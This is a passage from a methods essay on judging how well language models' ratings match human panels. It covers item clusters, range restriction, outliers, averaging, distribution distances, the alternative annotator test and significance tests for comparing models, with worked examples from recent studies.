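Clusters like these are probably common in research on AI and morality. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgements of curated scenarios. Dillion and colleagues' article gives correlations for different groups of people but not for different types of act, so it doesn't show how well GPT-3.5 ranked the immoral acts relative to one another.

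In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) created the clusters on purpose. They had 34 models rate 12 fictional students as potential friends on a scale from 1 to 7, and wrote four of the profiles to be attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. The average ratings of these groups were 6.16, 4.70 and 2.93, and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.951.

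Most of the 0.951 rank correlation comes from differences between the three groups of profiles. If two models ranked the groups in the same order but ordered the profiles within each group at random, their rank correlation would still be about 0.90. The observed 0.951 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 within the groups. This estimate is rough because one unattractive profile had a higher average than one mixed profile.

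Mahmud and colleagues then had 198 people rate six shortened profiles, two from each group. The people and the models ordered the profiles similarly, but the models rated the attractive ones higher and the unattractive ones lower than people did, the same exaggeration that Grizzard's team found. A rater who orders the three groups correctly has a rank correlation of at least 0.83, even if they reverse the two profiles within every group. The design is therefore well suited to testing whether models can tell the groups apart, but it provides little evidence about finer distinctions.

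The remedy is to report a separate correlation for each group, but groups of ten are too small for this because chance alone can produce correlations of 0.6 in either direction. The researcher can instead subtract each group's average from its items' ratings, separately for the panel and the model, and calculate one correlation across all 20 items. In the example above, this correlation would be 0. Groups are best defined by the items' content or by how the researcher chose the items, because dividing them by the panel's ratings would itself narrow the range of ratings within each group.

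### Items that are too alike

Range restriction is the opposite problem, where a correlation is low because the items hardly differ. In the next example, a model is always off by one point.

| Clip | Panel's mean | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |

For all eight clips, the correlation is 0.92. For clips 5 to 8 alone it is 0.75, although the mean absolute error is 1 in both cases. When a model's errors are unrelated to the panel's means, the correlation is

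$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the panel's means and $e$ is that of the model's errors. With errors of 1, a set of very similar clips with an $s$ of 0.5 would give a correlation of only 0.45. Noise in the panel's ratings makes things worse, because it stays the same while the real differences between items shrink, and this lowers the correlation ceiling.

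This can happen without any deliberate selection. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the rated answers came from GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all of which handle ordinary business questions well. The experts' average score on the quality mentioned earlier was 4.59 out of 5, which left little room for answers to differ. If the experts had used only 4s and 5s, 41 per cent of the scores would have been 4s, and the standard deviation would have been 0.49. The rank correlation of 0.70 is respectable under these conditions. Adding some deliberately terrible answers would probably have raised it without making the AI judge any better.

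Psychologists have a standard correction for range restriction. If the full set of items has a standard deviation $u$ times that of the restricted set, the estimated correlation for the full set is

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{u\, r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

For clips 5 to 8, $r$ is 0.75 and $u$ is 2.05, so the formula gives 0.92, which matches the correlation for all eight clips. The formula assumes that the model's errors are equally large across the whole range. That is doubtful for moral acts, where a model may rate murder and rescue accurately but make larger errors on white lies.

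The right range of messages for a test depends on how the model will be used, so neither 0.92 nor 0.75 is its true correlation. A company that wants to detect abusive messages among ordinary ones should test the model on that mixture. If a simple filter handles the easy cases and the model rates only borderline messages, the test should contain only those, even though the correlation will be lower.

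### One extreme item

A single unusual item can have the same effect as a cluster. Here, a panel and a model rate how wrong five acts are, from 0 to 10.

| Act | Panel's mean | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping a library book | 2 | 4 |
| Reading a friend's diary | 4 | 2 |
| Lying on a dating profile | 4 | 4 |
| Torturing a dog | 10 | 10 |

The correlation is 0 for the first four acts. Adding the fifth raises it to 0.91 because that act is far above average in both columns and contributes most of the covariance. Spearman's ρ, which uses only ranks, rises to 0.56.

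A single extreme item has less effect in a larger study, but it can still distort the correlation. If the two columns are unrelated across 99 items and the hundredth item is five standard deviations above the average in both, the correlation is about 0.20. An extreme item can also sharply lower a high correlation, as in the earlier example of a refusal recorded as 0.

Researchers should calculate the correlation with and without such an item, and report both figures if they differ much. Simply deleting the item would hide a serious fault in any model that fails to recognise torture as wrong, and would give no credit to models that do recognise it.

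### Averaging over people and over answers

As shown earlier, a model's ratings correlate more closely with a large panel's average than with one person's ratings. In the attractiveness study, the rank correlation for GPT, Claude and Gemini was 0.43 to 0.46 with individual people and 0.74 to 0.76 with the average of all the people.

The difference comes almost entirely from averaging the human ratings. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.59. If a model and a person share nothing beyond what each has in common with the group's average, their correlation should be the product of their correlations with that average. For a model at 0.75, this is 0.75 × 0.59, or 0.44, which is what the study found. For Grok, the same calculation gives 0.34, and the observed figure was 0.33. Two people should correlate at 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.35, and they did. The claim that a model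 "agrees with people more than people agree with one another" may therefore be true but unremarkable. The models also had an advantage because their answers were averaged over many runs, while each person rated each face once.

Averaging over items changes the result in another way. Suppose three chatbots each write three answers, which people and an AI judge then rate.

| Chatbot | People's ratings | Judge's ratings | People's average | Judge's average |
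|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 6 | 5, 2, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3, 5, 7 | 6, 3, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 4, 7 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.22 for the nine single answers and 1 for the three chatbots' averages. Both figures are correct, but the judge is perfect only for deciding which chatbot is best. It is almost useless for deciding whether to show a user a particular answer.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides an example of averaging with real ratings. Contreras collected 2,500 answers to everyday prompts from 25 language models. 151 people rated 300 of the answers for qualities such as caution and wordiness, and three AI judges rated all of them. Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model and correlated the averages.

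| Quality | Correlation between people and AI judges | Reliability of the human averages | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusals) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The reliabilities are low even though each model's average is based on about 37 human ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one rating of one answer has a reliability of only about 0.01 to 0.04 as a measure of the model that wrote it. People agreed much more about the answers themselves, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. This gap arises because a model's answers to different prompts vary far more than the models differ from one another. Averaging reduces this variation, so a correlation between averages can be much higher than one between single answers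 from the same raters.

Averaging also leaves fewer data points. Contreras reduced thousands of ratings to 25 pairs of numbers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the responsiveness correlation ran from 0.06 to 0.86. A correlation based on so few models could easily change if the study included others.

Averaging also doesn't help when the measure itself is wrong. Contreras also gave each model a questionnaire of 300 statements about its own behaviour, 30 times over. The averaged scores were extremely stable, but on average they correlated only 0.09 with people's ratings of how the models actually behaved. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it as slightly less guarded than the typical model, while people rated it as much more guarded.

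For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against the AI judges would have thought it worked. Contreras tested many combinations, so this contrast needs to be replicated, but it is a good reason to compare at least some AI ratings with human ones.

### Plots and checks

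A scatter plot with one point per item reveals most of these problems if both axes cover the same range. Plotting software usually stretches each axis to fit the data, which hides any shift or compression. In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, each plot shows 385 words and both axes run from 0 to 5, so a perfect match would put every point on the diagonal. Grandas and colleagues draw both the diagonal and the best-fitting line. Nearly all their points lie above the diagonal, so the models rated nearly every item higher than people did.

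| Distortion | What to look for | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Points mostly on one side of the diagonal | Signed bias, overall and for each type of item |
| Exaggeration or compression | Points that cross the diagonal at a steeper or flatter angle | Slope of the best-fitting line |
| Clumped scores | Points in a few straight rows | Number of different scores and share of tied pairs |
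| Clusters of items | Separate clouds, with a different colour for each group | Correlation after subtracting group averages |
| Range restriction | Points crowded into a small part of the plot | Standard deviation of the panel's means, and the mean absolute error |
| Extreme item | One point far from the rest | Highest and lowest correlation when leaving out one item at a time |
| Averaging | Single ratings that scatter widely around the averages | Correlations for single ratings and for averages, with the number of ratings in each average |

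A histogram of each set of ratings is a useful addition because it shows clumping and differences in how the scale is used. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, all four models' ratings of how easily a word brings a picture to mind correlated with human ratings at more than 0.82, but Llama 3.1 405B's ratings were not distributed much like the human ones.

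When the panel is small and its means are on the horizontal axis, noise in those means spreads the points sideways and flattens the fitted line. For a perfect model, the expected slope equals the reliability of the panel's means, so a slope of 0.8 with a reliability of 0.8 is not a sign that the model compresses its scores.

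## Comparing a model with individual people and their spread of opinion

Suppose half of a panel rates a film clip 1 for sadness, the other half rates it 5, and a model rates it 3 every time. The panel's mean is also 3, so the model's error measured against the mean is zero, even though no viewer gave the clip a 3. A hospital using the model to avoid films that some patients find unbearable would get no warning, and a researcher who checked only item means wouldn't notice that the model's ratings don't reflect the split.

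### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that ratings have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, half of the model's 3s have to move down to 1 and half up to 5, so the distance is 2. On a scale from 1 to $K$, the formula is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ is the share of people who answer $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the same share for the model. In the example, $P_k$ is 0.5 for each rating from 1 to 4, while $Q_k$ is 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each of the four differences is 0.5, and they add up to 2.

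The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how common each rating is, without regard to how far apart the ratings are. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of people's and the model's answers that equal $k$, and $m_k$ is the average of the two shares, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

A share of zero adds nothing to the sum. For the film clip, $m_k$ is 0.25 for a rating of 1, 0.5 for a 3 and 0.25 for a 5. Each nonzero share is twice its average, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the divergence is 1, its maximum. Two distributions reach this maximum whenever they have no answer in common.

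The table compares four models with the same divided panel.

| Model's answers | Mean | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Each rating equally often | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 60 per cent 1, 40 per cent 5 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The last model is the only one with the wrong mean, but its distribution is by far the most realistic. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for the top two rows because it doesn't account for 2 being close to 1. It suits unordered categories, such as the names of emotions, while the Wasserstein distance suits rating scales. Published divergences aren't always comparable, because some programs use natural logarithms, which lower the maximum to 0.69, and others report the square root.

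Both measures need more ratings per item than a mean does. If a population divides evenly between 1 and 5, the members of a three-person panel will sometimes all give the same rating. Even a model that reproduced the population's distribution exactly would be a full point away from three-person panels on average. The distance between two human panels of the same size is therefore a fairer standard than zero.

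Elangovan and colleagues deal with small panels by pooling items. They group items by median human rating, calculate the divergence between all the human and all the model ratings in each group, and average the results, giving more weight to larger groups. Pooling can hide errors, though. Suppose three people rate one clip 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 3 and 5, while the model swaps the two sets of ratings. Both clips have a median of 3, so they are pooled and the divergence is 0, although the model is wrong about which clip divides people. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend the measure only as a supplement to others.

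### Models that vary less than people

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate published collections of emotional words and pictures. They ran each model 20 times at a temperature of 1 and told it to use the full range of the scale. GPT-4o's average ratings of words correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for five basic emotions, 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. But in every comparison, a model's 20 ratings of an item varied less than people's ratings did.

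This is unsurprising, since the 20 "participants" were one model answering the same prompt. Even a narrow spread could help researchers find the items that divide people, if it were wider for those items.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested whether it does. They took 2,000 comments from Reddit, a discussion website, which three to five people each had labelled with one or more of 28 options, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. Four models labelled each comment 40 times. To measure disagreement about a comment, the researchers used entropy:

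$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 if every label is the same and 1 if the labels divide evenly between two emotions. It rises further as the labels spread over more emotions. The last column shows how well the entropy of a model's labels tracked the entropy of people's labels.

| Model | Divergence from people's labels | Correlation between entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
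| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on this collection | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The variation in the four models' answers was therefore a poor predictor of which comments people disagreed about. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes answers more random, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554.

Part of the gap is noise, because three to five people give only a rough idea of how much a whole population disagrees. Results from RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, show that noise can't explain all of it, although RoBERTa may have been trained on some of the test comments. The four general models were also small or cheap, and the prompt asked them which emotions a comment expressed, not how people would disagree about it. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion et al., 2026) found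 that asking for the share of people who would choose each answer gave much better distributions than repeating the question.

A second test, with sentences rated from 1 to 5, shows that a small average error can also be misleading. Qwen had the lowest mean absolute error (0.41, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini), but its valence ratings correlated less well with people's (0.49, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini). Qwen's ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, which avoided large errors but didn't distinguish the sentences very well.

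### Do models match people best where people disagree?

Elangovan and colleagues argue that a model only seems to match the human majority because so many of the human labels are noisy. On the sentence pairs described earlier, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the majority and the model. On the pairs where all five people agreed, these figures were 1.00 and 0.83.

Their simulation with a program that labels items at random supports the warning. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random answer always matches one of them, so the program's rate of agreement with people on those items is 50%, compared with 0% between the people themselves.

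The figures of 1.00 and 0.83 are weaker evidence because selecting unanimous pairs forces the human figure to 1, and the model's figure comes from a comparison with the majority. To see how an ordinary person would score under these conditions, suppose that everyone in a population gives the more popular answer to every yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time. Five people answer a question, and then a sixth person from the same population answers it.

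| How the five answered | Share of questions | Agreement between two of the five | Sixth person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 59% | 100% | 90% |
| Four agreed | 33% | 60% | 90% |
| Three agreed | 8% | 40% | 82% |
| All questions | 100% | 82% | 89% |

The sixth person seems worse than the others on unanimous questions and better on the rest, as the model did, so this pattern doesn't show that a model differs from people.

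The published figures allow a fairer comparison. All five people agreed on 58 per cent of the sentence pairs, and four of the five agreed on another 25 per cent. If we set aside one person at random, the other four agree on 63 per cent of the pairs, made up of the original 58 per cent and the fifth of the 25 per cent where the person set aside was the only one who disagreed. The fifth person therefore agreed with four unanimous people 58 times out of 63, or 92 per cent of the time. The model matched five unanimous people 89 per cent of the time. A sixth person would probably have done slightly better than 92 per cent, so the model falls short of a person by a few percentage points, rather than by the 11 points that separate it from perfect agreement.

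The comparison with a majority also matters in Elangovan and colleagues' results for Mistral Large 2 on SummEval, in which three experts rated the coherence of news summaries.

| Summaries | Alpha among experts | Alpha between the model and the experts' median | Alpha between the model and one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| All three experts agreed (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
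| All three gave different ratings (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

On the summaries that divided the experts, comparing the model with one expert instead of the median removes about half of the model's apparent advantage. Much of the rest must come from selecting summaries on which the experts disagreed, because this necessarily lowers the experts' own alpha.

Splitting items by human agreement is still a good idea, because a model's mistakes on clear cases matter most. But the researcher should first set one person aside, then sort the items by how much the others agree, and compare both the model and that person with the others.

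### Predicting one person's answers

Some studies report that a model predicts a person's answers better than another person does. This can be a very low standard. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, so that a single rating has a reliability of 0.25. The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with one person's ratings is then √0.25, or 0.50.

By the product rule from the attractiveness study, a less accurate model's correlation with one person is 0.50 times its correlation with the population's true averages. It therefore matches another person's 0.25 if it correlates at only 0.50 with the true averages, which means explaining a quarter of their variance. In general, the required correlation is the square root of the reliability, so a model can beat an individual more easily when people disagree more. To match an individual, it needs 0.80 where two people correlate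 at 0.64, but only 0.32 where they correlate at 0.10.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions of taste. The researchers showed 2,907 people on Prolific pairs of short biographies of fictional characters and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The biographies varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. The researchers weighted the participants to match US adults on age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the human results were public, so it can't have memorised them.

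| Compared with a person's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

By the square-root rule, a model with a correlation of 0.47 with the population's average preferences would agree with an individual as well as another person does. Even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did slightly better than another person, with a correlation of 0.26 with individuals. GPT-5.4's lead over other people is therefore weak evidence that it understands what people value.

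Abdel Haq and colleagues provide better evidence by separating noise from differences in taste. The correlation of 0.49 between people's repeated choices implies that they answered as if at random about 30 per cent of the time. Without that noise, an average of 80 per cent of people would prefer the same life in a pair. If GPT-5.4 always identified the majority's favourite but still answered with its slight randomness, its choices would correlate with individuals' at 0.38 or 0.39. Its actual correlations of 0.33 and 0.36 are close to that maximum. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's favourite in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent when it reasoned first. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 points, so the true rates could be much lower, or as high as 100 per cent.

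If 80 per cent of people prefer one option, a model that always picks it can't identify the other 20 per cent. Giving GPT-5.4 a participant's demographic details and answers to eight questions about attitudes didn't noticeably improve its predictions of that person's choices. Better predictions of choices also didn't mean better estimates of what people value. GPT-5.4's answers gave a longer life, relative to income, 44 per cent more weight than people's answers did when it responded directly, and 126 per cent more when it reasoned first.

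A similar problem affects *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support partly from Hippocratic AI, which makes one of the ranked models. People and models read a conversation with someone in distress and chose the better of two replies. *HEART* reports that they agreed on 78.7 per cent of 1,125 comparisons, "closely matching" the 79.5 per cent agreement among people.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The study defines human-model agreement as how often the majority of the model judges matches the majority of five people. If the human figure describes agreement between two individuals, the fair question is how often one more person would match that majority. The answer depends on how agreement varies between comparisons:

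- If all comparisons are equally difficult, two people who agree 79.5 per cent of the time each choose the more popular reply about 88 per cent of the time. One more person would then match the majority of five about 87 per cent of the time.
- If some comparisons are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, one more person would match the majority only 79.5 per cent of the time.

The models were therefore somewhere between one and eight percentage points worse than a typical person, even though they voted as a group.

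*HEART* also reports that human-model agreement fell to 61.3 per cent on ambiguous comparisons, where neither the people nor the models had a clear favourite. A drop is to be expected on such comparisons, because when five people split three to two, only 60 per cent of them agree with their own majority.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace human raters. It avoids the uneven comparisons above, because it compares the model and each person with the same group of other people. The test has five steps:

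1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and calculates, for each item, how far that person's rating and the model's rating are from the ratings of the remaining people.
3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
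4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the extra cost of using people.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ann rates a clip 2, Ben rates it 4, Cho rates it 5 and the model rates it 4. For numerical ratings, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference. If we set Ann aside, the model's distance from Ben and Cho is √((0 + 1)/2), or 0.71, and Ann's is √((4 + 9)/2), or 2.55, so the model is closer to them than Ann is. If we set Ben aside instead, he and the model tie because they gave the same rating.

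Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. This allowance lets a model "win" against someone who did better. Suppose the model is at least as close as Ann on 78 of 100 items, and Ann is at least as close as the model on 82. The model wins with an ε of 0.2, because 100 items are enough to conclude that it trails Ann by less than 20 percentage points. They aren't enough to conclude that the gap is less than 10 points, so the model doesn't win with an ε of 0.1. A study that reports a pass should therefore state and justify its ε.

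Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, photographs of skin lesions and advice to queer teenagers. They used six models, all now obsolete. On eight datasets, at least one model passed with a simple prompt, and on a ninth, at least one passed when the prompt included four rated examples. Results also varied within datasets. For skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape.

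A model can pass the test proposed by Calderon and colleagues without reproducing the spread of opinion. They prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the panel's mean, or the majority's answer if the ratings are categories. Suppose three viewers rate a clip 1, three rate it 5, and the model rates it 3. If one of the viewers who answered 1 is set aside, the model is 2 points from each of the other five, while that viewer's root-mean-square distance from them is 3.1. The same happens with every other viewer, so on clips like this the model beats all six people with an answer that none of them gave. For inherently subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues recommend developing other methods, and they describe a version of the test that gives more weight to minority opinions.

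The test can also favour a model that hardly distinguishes between items. To compare models, Calderon and colleagues average each model's shares from step 3 over all the people. On SummEval, a small Mistral model scored 0.62 on this measure, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. GPT-4o scored 0.48, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of the ratings. If people give most summaries a 5, a model can score well by giving nearly every summary a 5.

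A failure is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on the number of items. With an ε of 0.2, the best models usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, but with an ε of 0.1 they typically needed 100 to 150. Careless human raters are also easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed with one another.

### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

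All of these comparisons assume that each person has one answer to each question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that someone may find several answers reasonable. For example, whether "only an idiot would drive in this weather" is toxic may depend on who is about to drive. If a survey allows only one answer, people who find several reasonable have to choose between them.

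Suppose 25 out of 100 people would accept only "toxic" as a label for a comment, 45 would accept only "not toxic", and 30 would accept either. If the 30 split evenly when forced to choose, the survey records 40 "toxic" and 60 "not toxic". If they all choose "not toxic", it records 25 and 75, although nobody's view of the comment has changed. A model that also rates both labels acceptable, but outputs "toxic" when forced to choose, would then seem to disagree with those 30 people.

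Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices alone how many people would have accepted both answers. A result of 40 to 60 could also come from 40 people who accept only "toxic" and 60 who accept only "not toxic". They therefore suggest asking people and models to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, 55 people would mark "toxic". A website that removes whatever most people could reasonably call toxic would delete the comment based on these answers, but keep it based on the forced choices alone.

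The question format can change which model looks best. In one test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small second to last when the researchers used forced choices. When people could mark several answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that, in the worst case, the usual method selects a model that performs 31 per cent worse than the best choice.

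Guerdan and colleagues also criticise Elangovan and colleagues' use of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because that measure compares forced choices. The Wasserstein distance has the same limitation. For a yes-or-no question, a simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible combinations of acceptable answers, so letting raters tick more than one answer is easier than adding an option for each combination.

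The problem is probably most serious for questions that ask people to apply a vague word such as "toxic" or "helpful". Someone unsure how sad a film made them feel is more likely to be choosing between neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4, and forcing that choice has little effect on the Wasserstein distance.

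## Interpreting large differences between models

When several models rate the same items, their correlations with the panel can differ greatly, as they did in Narayanan's study of news summaries. Before explaining such a gap, a researcher needs to know how much of it could be due to chance.

### How far chance spreads the results

A correlation from 60 film clips is an estimate, and another 60 clips of the same kind would give a somewhat different one. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method first converts the correlation to a scale on which chance errors are about equally large everywhere:

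$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

With $n$ items, the Fisher-transformed correlation $z$ has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a correlation of 0.80 on 60 items, $z$ is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.13, so the interval for $z$ runs from 0.84 to 1.36. This converts back to an interval of 0.69 to 0.88 for the correlation.

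| Items | Interval for r = 0.80 | Interval for r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

When many models are compared, some results will lie near the ends of this range. Suppose 20 models each have a true correlation of 0.80, and each rates its own set of 60 items. The lowest observed correlation would typically be about 0.69 and the highest about 0.87. A reader could easily mistake this spread for a real difference between mediocre and excellent models.

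In most studies, however, all the models rate the same items, and the researcher compares them with the same panel. If the items happen to be easy or the panel unusual, every model's correlation moves in the same direction, so the models' results stay closer together than they would if the errors were independent. If the 20 models also correlated with one another at 0.90, their results would typically range only from about 0.75 to 0.84.

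The difference between 0.30 and 0.90 is too large to be due to chance under either assumption. With 60 items, the interval for 0.30 ends at 0.51 and the interval for 0.90 begins at 0.84.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Researchers often compare two correlations by checking whether each differs significantly from zero, or whether their confidence intervals overlap, but neither check establishes whether the correlations differ from each other. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives an example from a study of 73 programming students. The ratio of index to ring finger length correlated with their grades at −0.22 for the right hand, which was significant, and at −0.13 for the left, which wasn't. But a direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.46, so the study provided no good evidence that the two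 correlations differed.

A direct test has to include the correlation between the two models. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, recommend the Williams test for this purpose:

$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_{12}^2 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 + 2r_{12}r_1r_2$$

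Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two models' correlations with the panel, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. The researcher compares $t$ with Student's t distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom.

A difference between two models' correlations with the panel is easier to detect when the models correlate strongly with each other. Suppose two models correlate with the panel at 0.80 and 0.70 on 60 items. Their separate 95% confidence intervals, 0.69 to 0.88 and 0.54 to 0.81, overlap a great deal. If the models correlate with each other at 0.85, the difference is still significant at the 0.05 level ($t$ = 2.29, p ≈ 0.03). If they correlate at only 0.60, it is not significant ($t$ = 1.51, p ≈ 0.14).

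Graham and Baldwin applied the test to programs that score machine translations. For Spanish-to-English translations, the program whose scores correlated most highly with human judgements was not significantly better than the next four.

García‐Pérez simulated ten tests of this kind and recommends five, including the Williams test. But with some forms of skewed or heavy-tailed data, even these five give false positives far too often. *cocor*, a free package for the statistics program R, can compare two correlations even if only the published coefficients are available.

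Researchers who have the ratings themselves can use a paired bootstrap, which doesn't assume normally distributed ratings. It has four steps:

1. Draw 60 items at random from the original 60, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' correlations with the panel on this draw, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
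4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences. If it excludes zero, the choice of items is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The researcher must use the same draw of items for both models, so that an unusually easy set helps both. If several items belong together, such as rewordings of one scenario, the researcher should draw the whole group. When 16 programs summarize 100 articles, both the programs and the articles are samples. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) found that resampling both gave the confidence intervals that held up best on new data. These intervals were rather wide, so researchers knew less about the quality of automatic scoring programs than single correlations suggested.

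Testing every pair of models can also produce false positives. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level, nine or ten pairs would differ significantly on average even if all the models were equally good. Naming a few comparisons in advance is safer.

### The best of many models

Picking the best of many models inflates the winner's measured correlation, just as picking the best of many prompts does. In the example of 20 equally good models tested on separate items, the winner's measured correlation is 0.87, but its true correlation is 0.80.

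*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on public rankings of language models. On a test of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place by solving 79.2 per cent. After correction for luck, their score was 78.3 per cent, and the test couldn't determine the order of a leading group of 13 models. Across 14 tests, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Selecting a winner inflates these success rates for the same reason that it inflates correlations with human ratings.

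As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the model on one random half of the items and report its correlation on the other half. Xu and colleagues used such splits to check their correction method. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and by 0.73 after. A study with only 60 items loses a lot of precision if it gives up half of them, so it is better for such a study to publish all the models' results than to highlight the winner.

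### What can separate 0.3 from 0.9

Noise in the panel's ratings can't by itself explain a large gap between two models, such as correlations of 0.30 and 0.90, because it multiplies every model's expected correlation by the same factor, the correlation ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.95, correcting for it raises the correlations to 0.32 and 0.95, and the second is still three times the first. The 0.90 also suggests that the panel's means are reliable enough for a model to correlate strongly with them.

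The cause must therefore be something that differs between the models or the ways the researcher used them.

| Cause | What it can do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable answers | Adds noise to one model's ratings but not another's | Run each model twice and correlate the runs |
| Refusals | Leaves each model with different items, or adds false zeros | Compare the models on the items that all of them rated |
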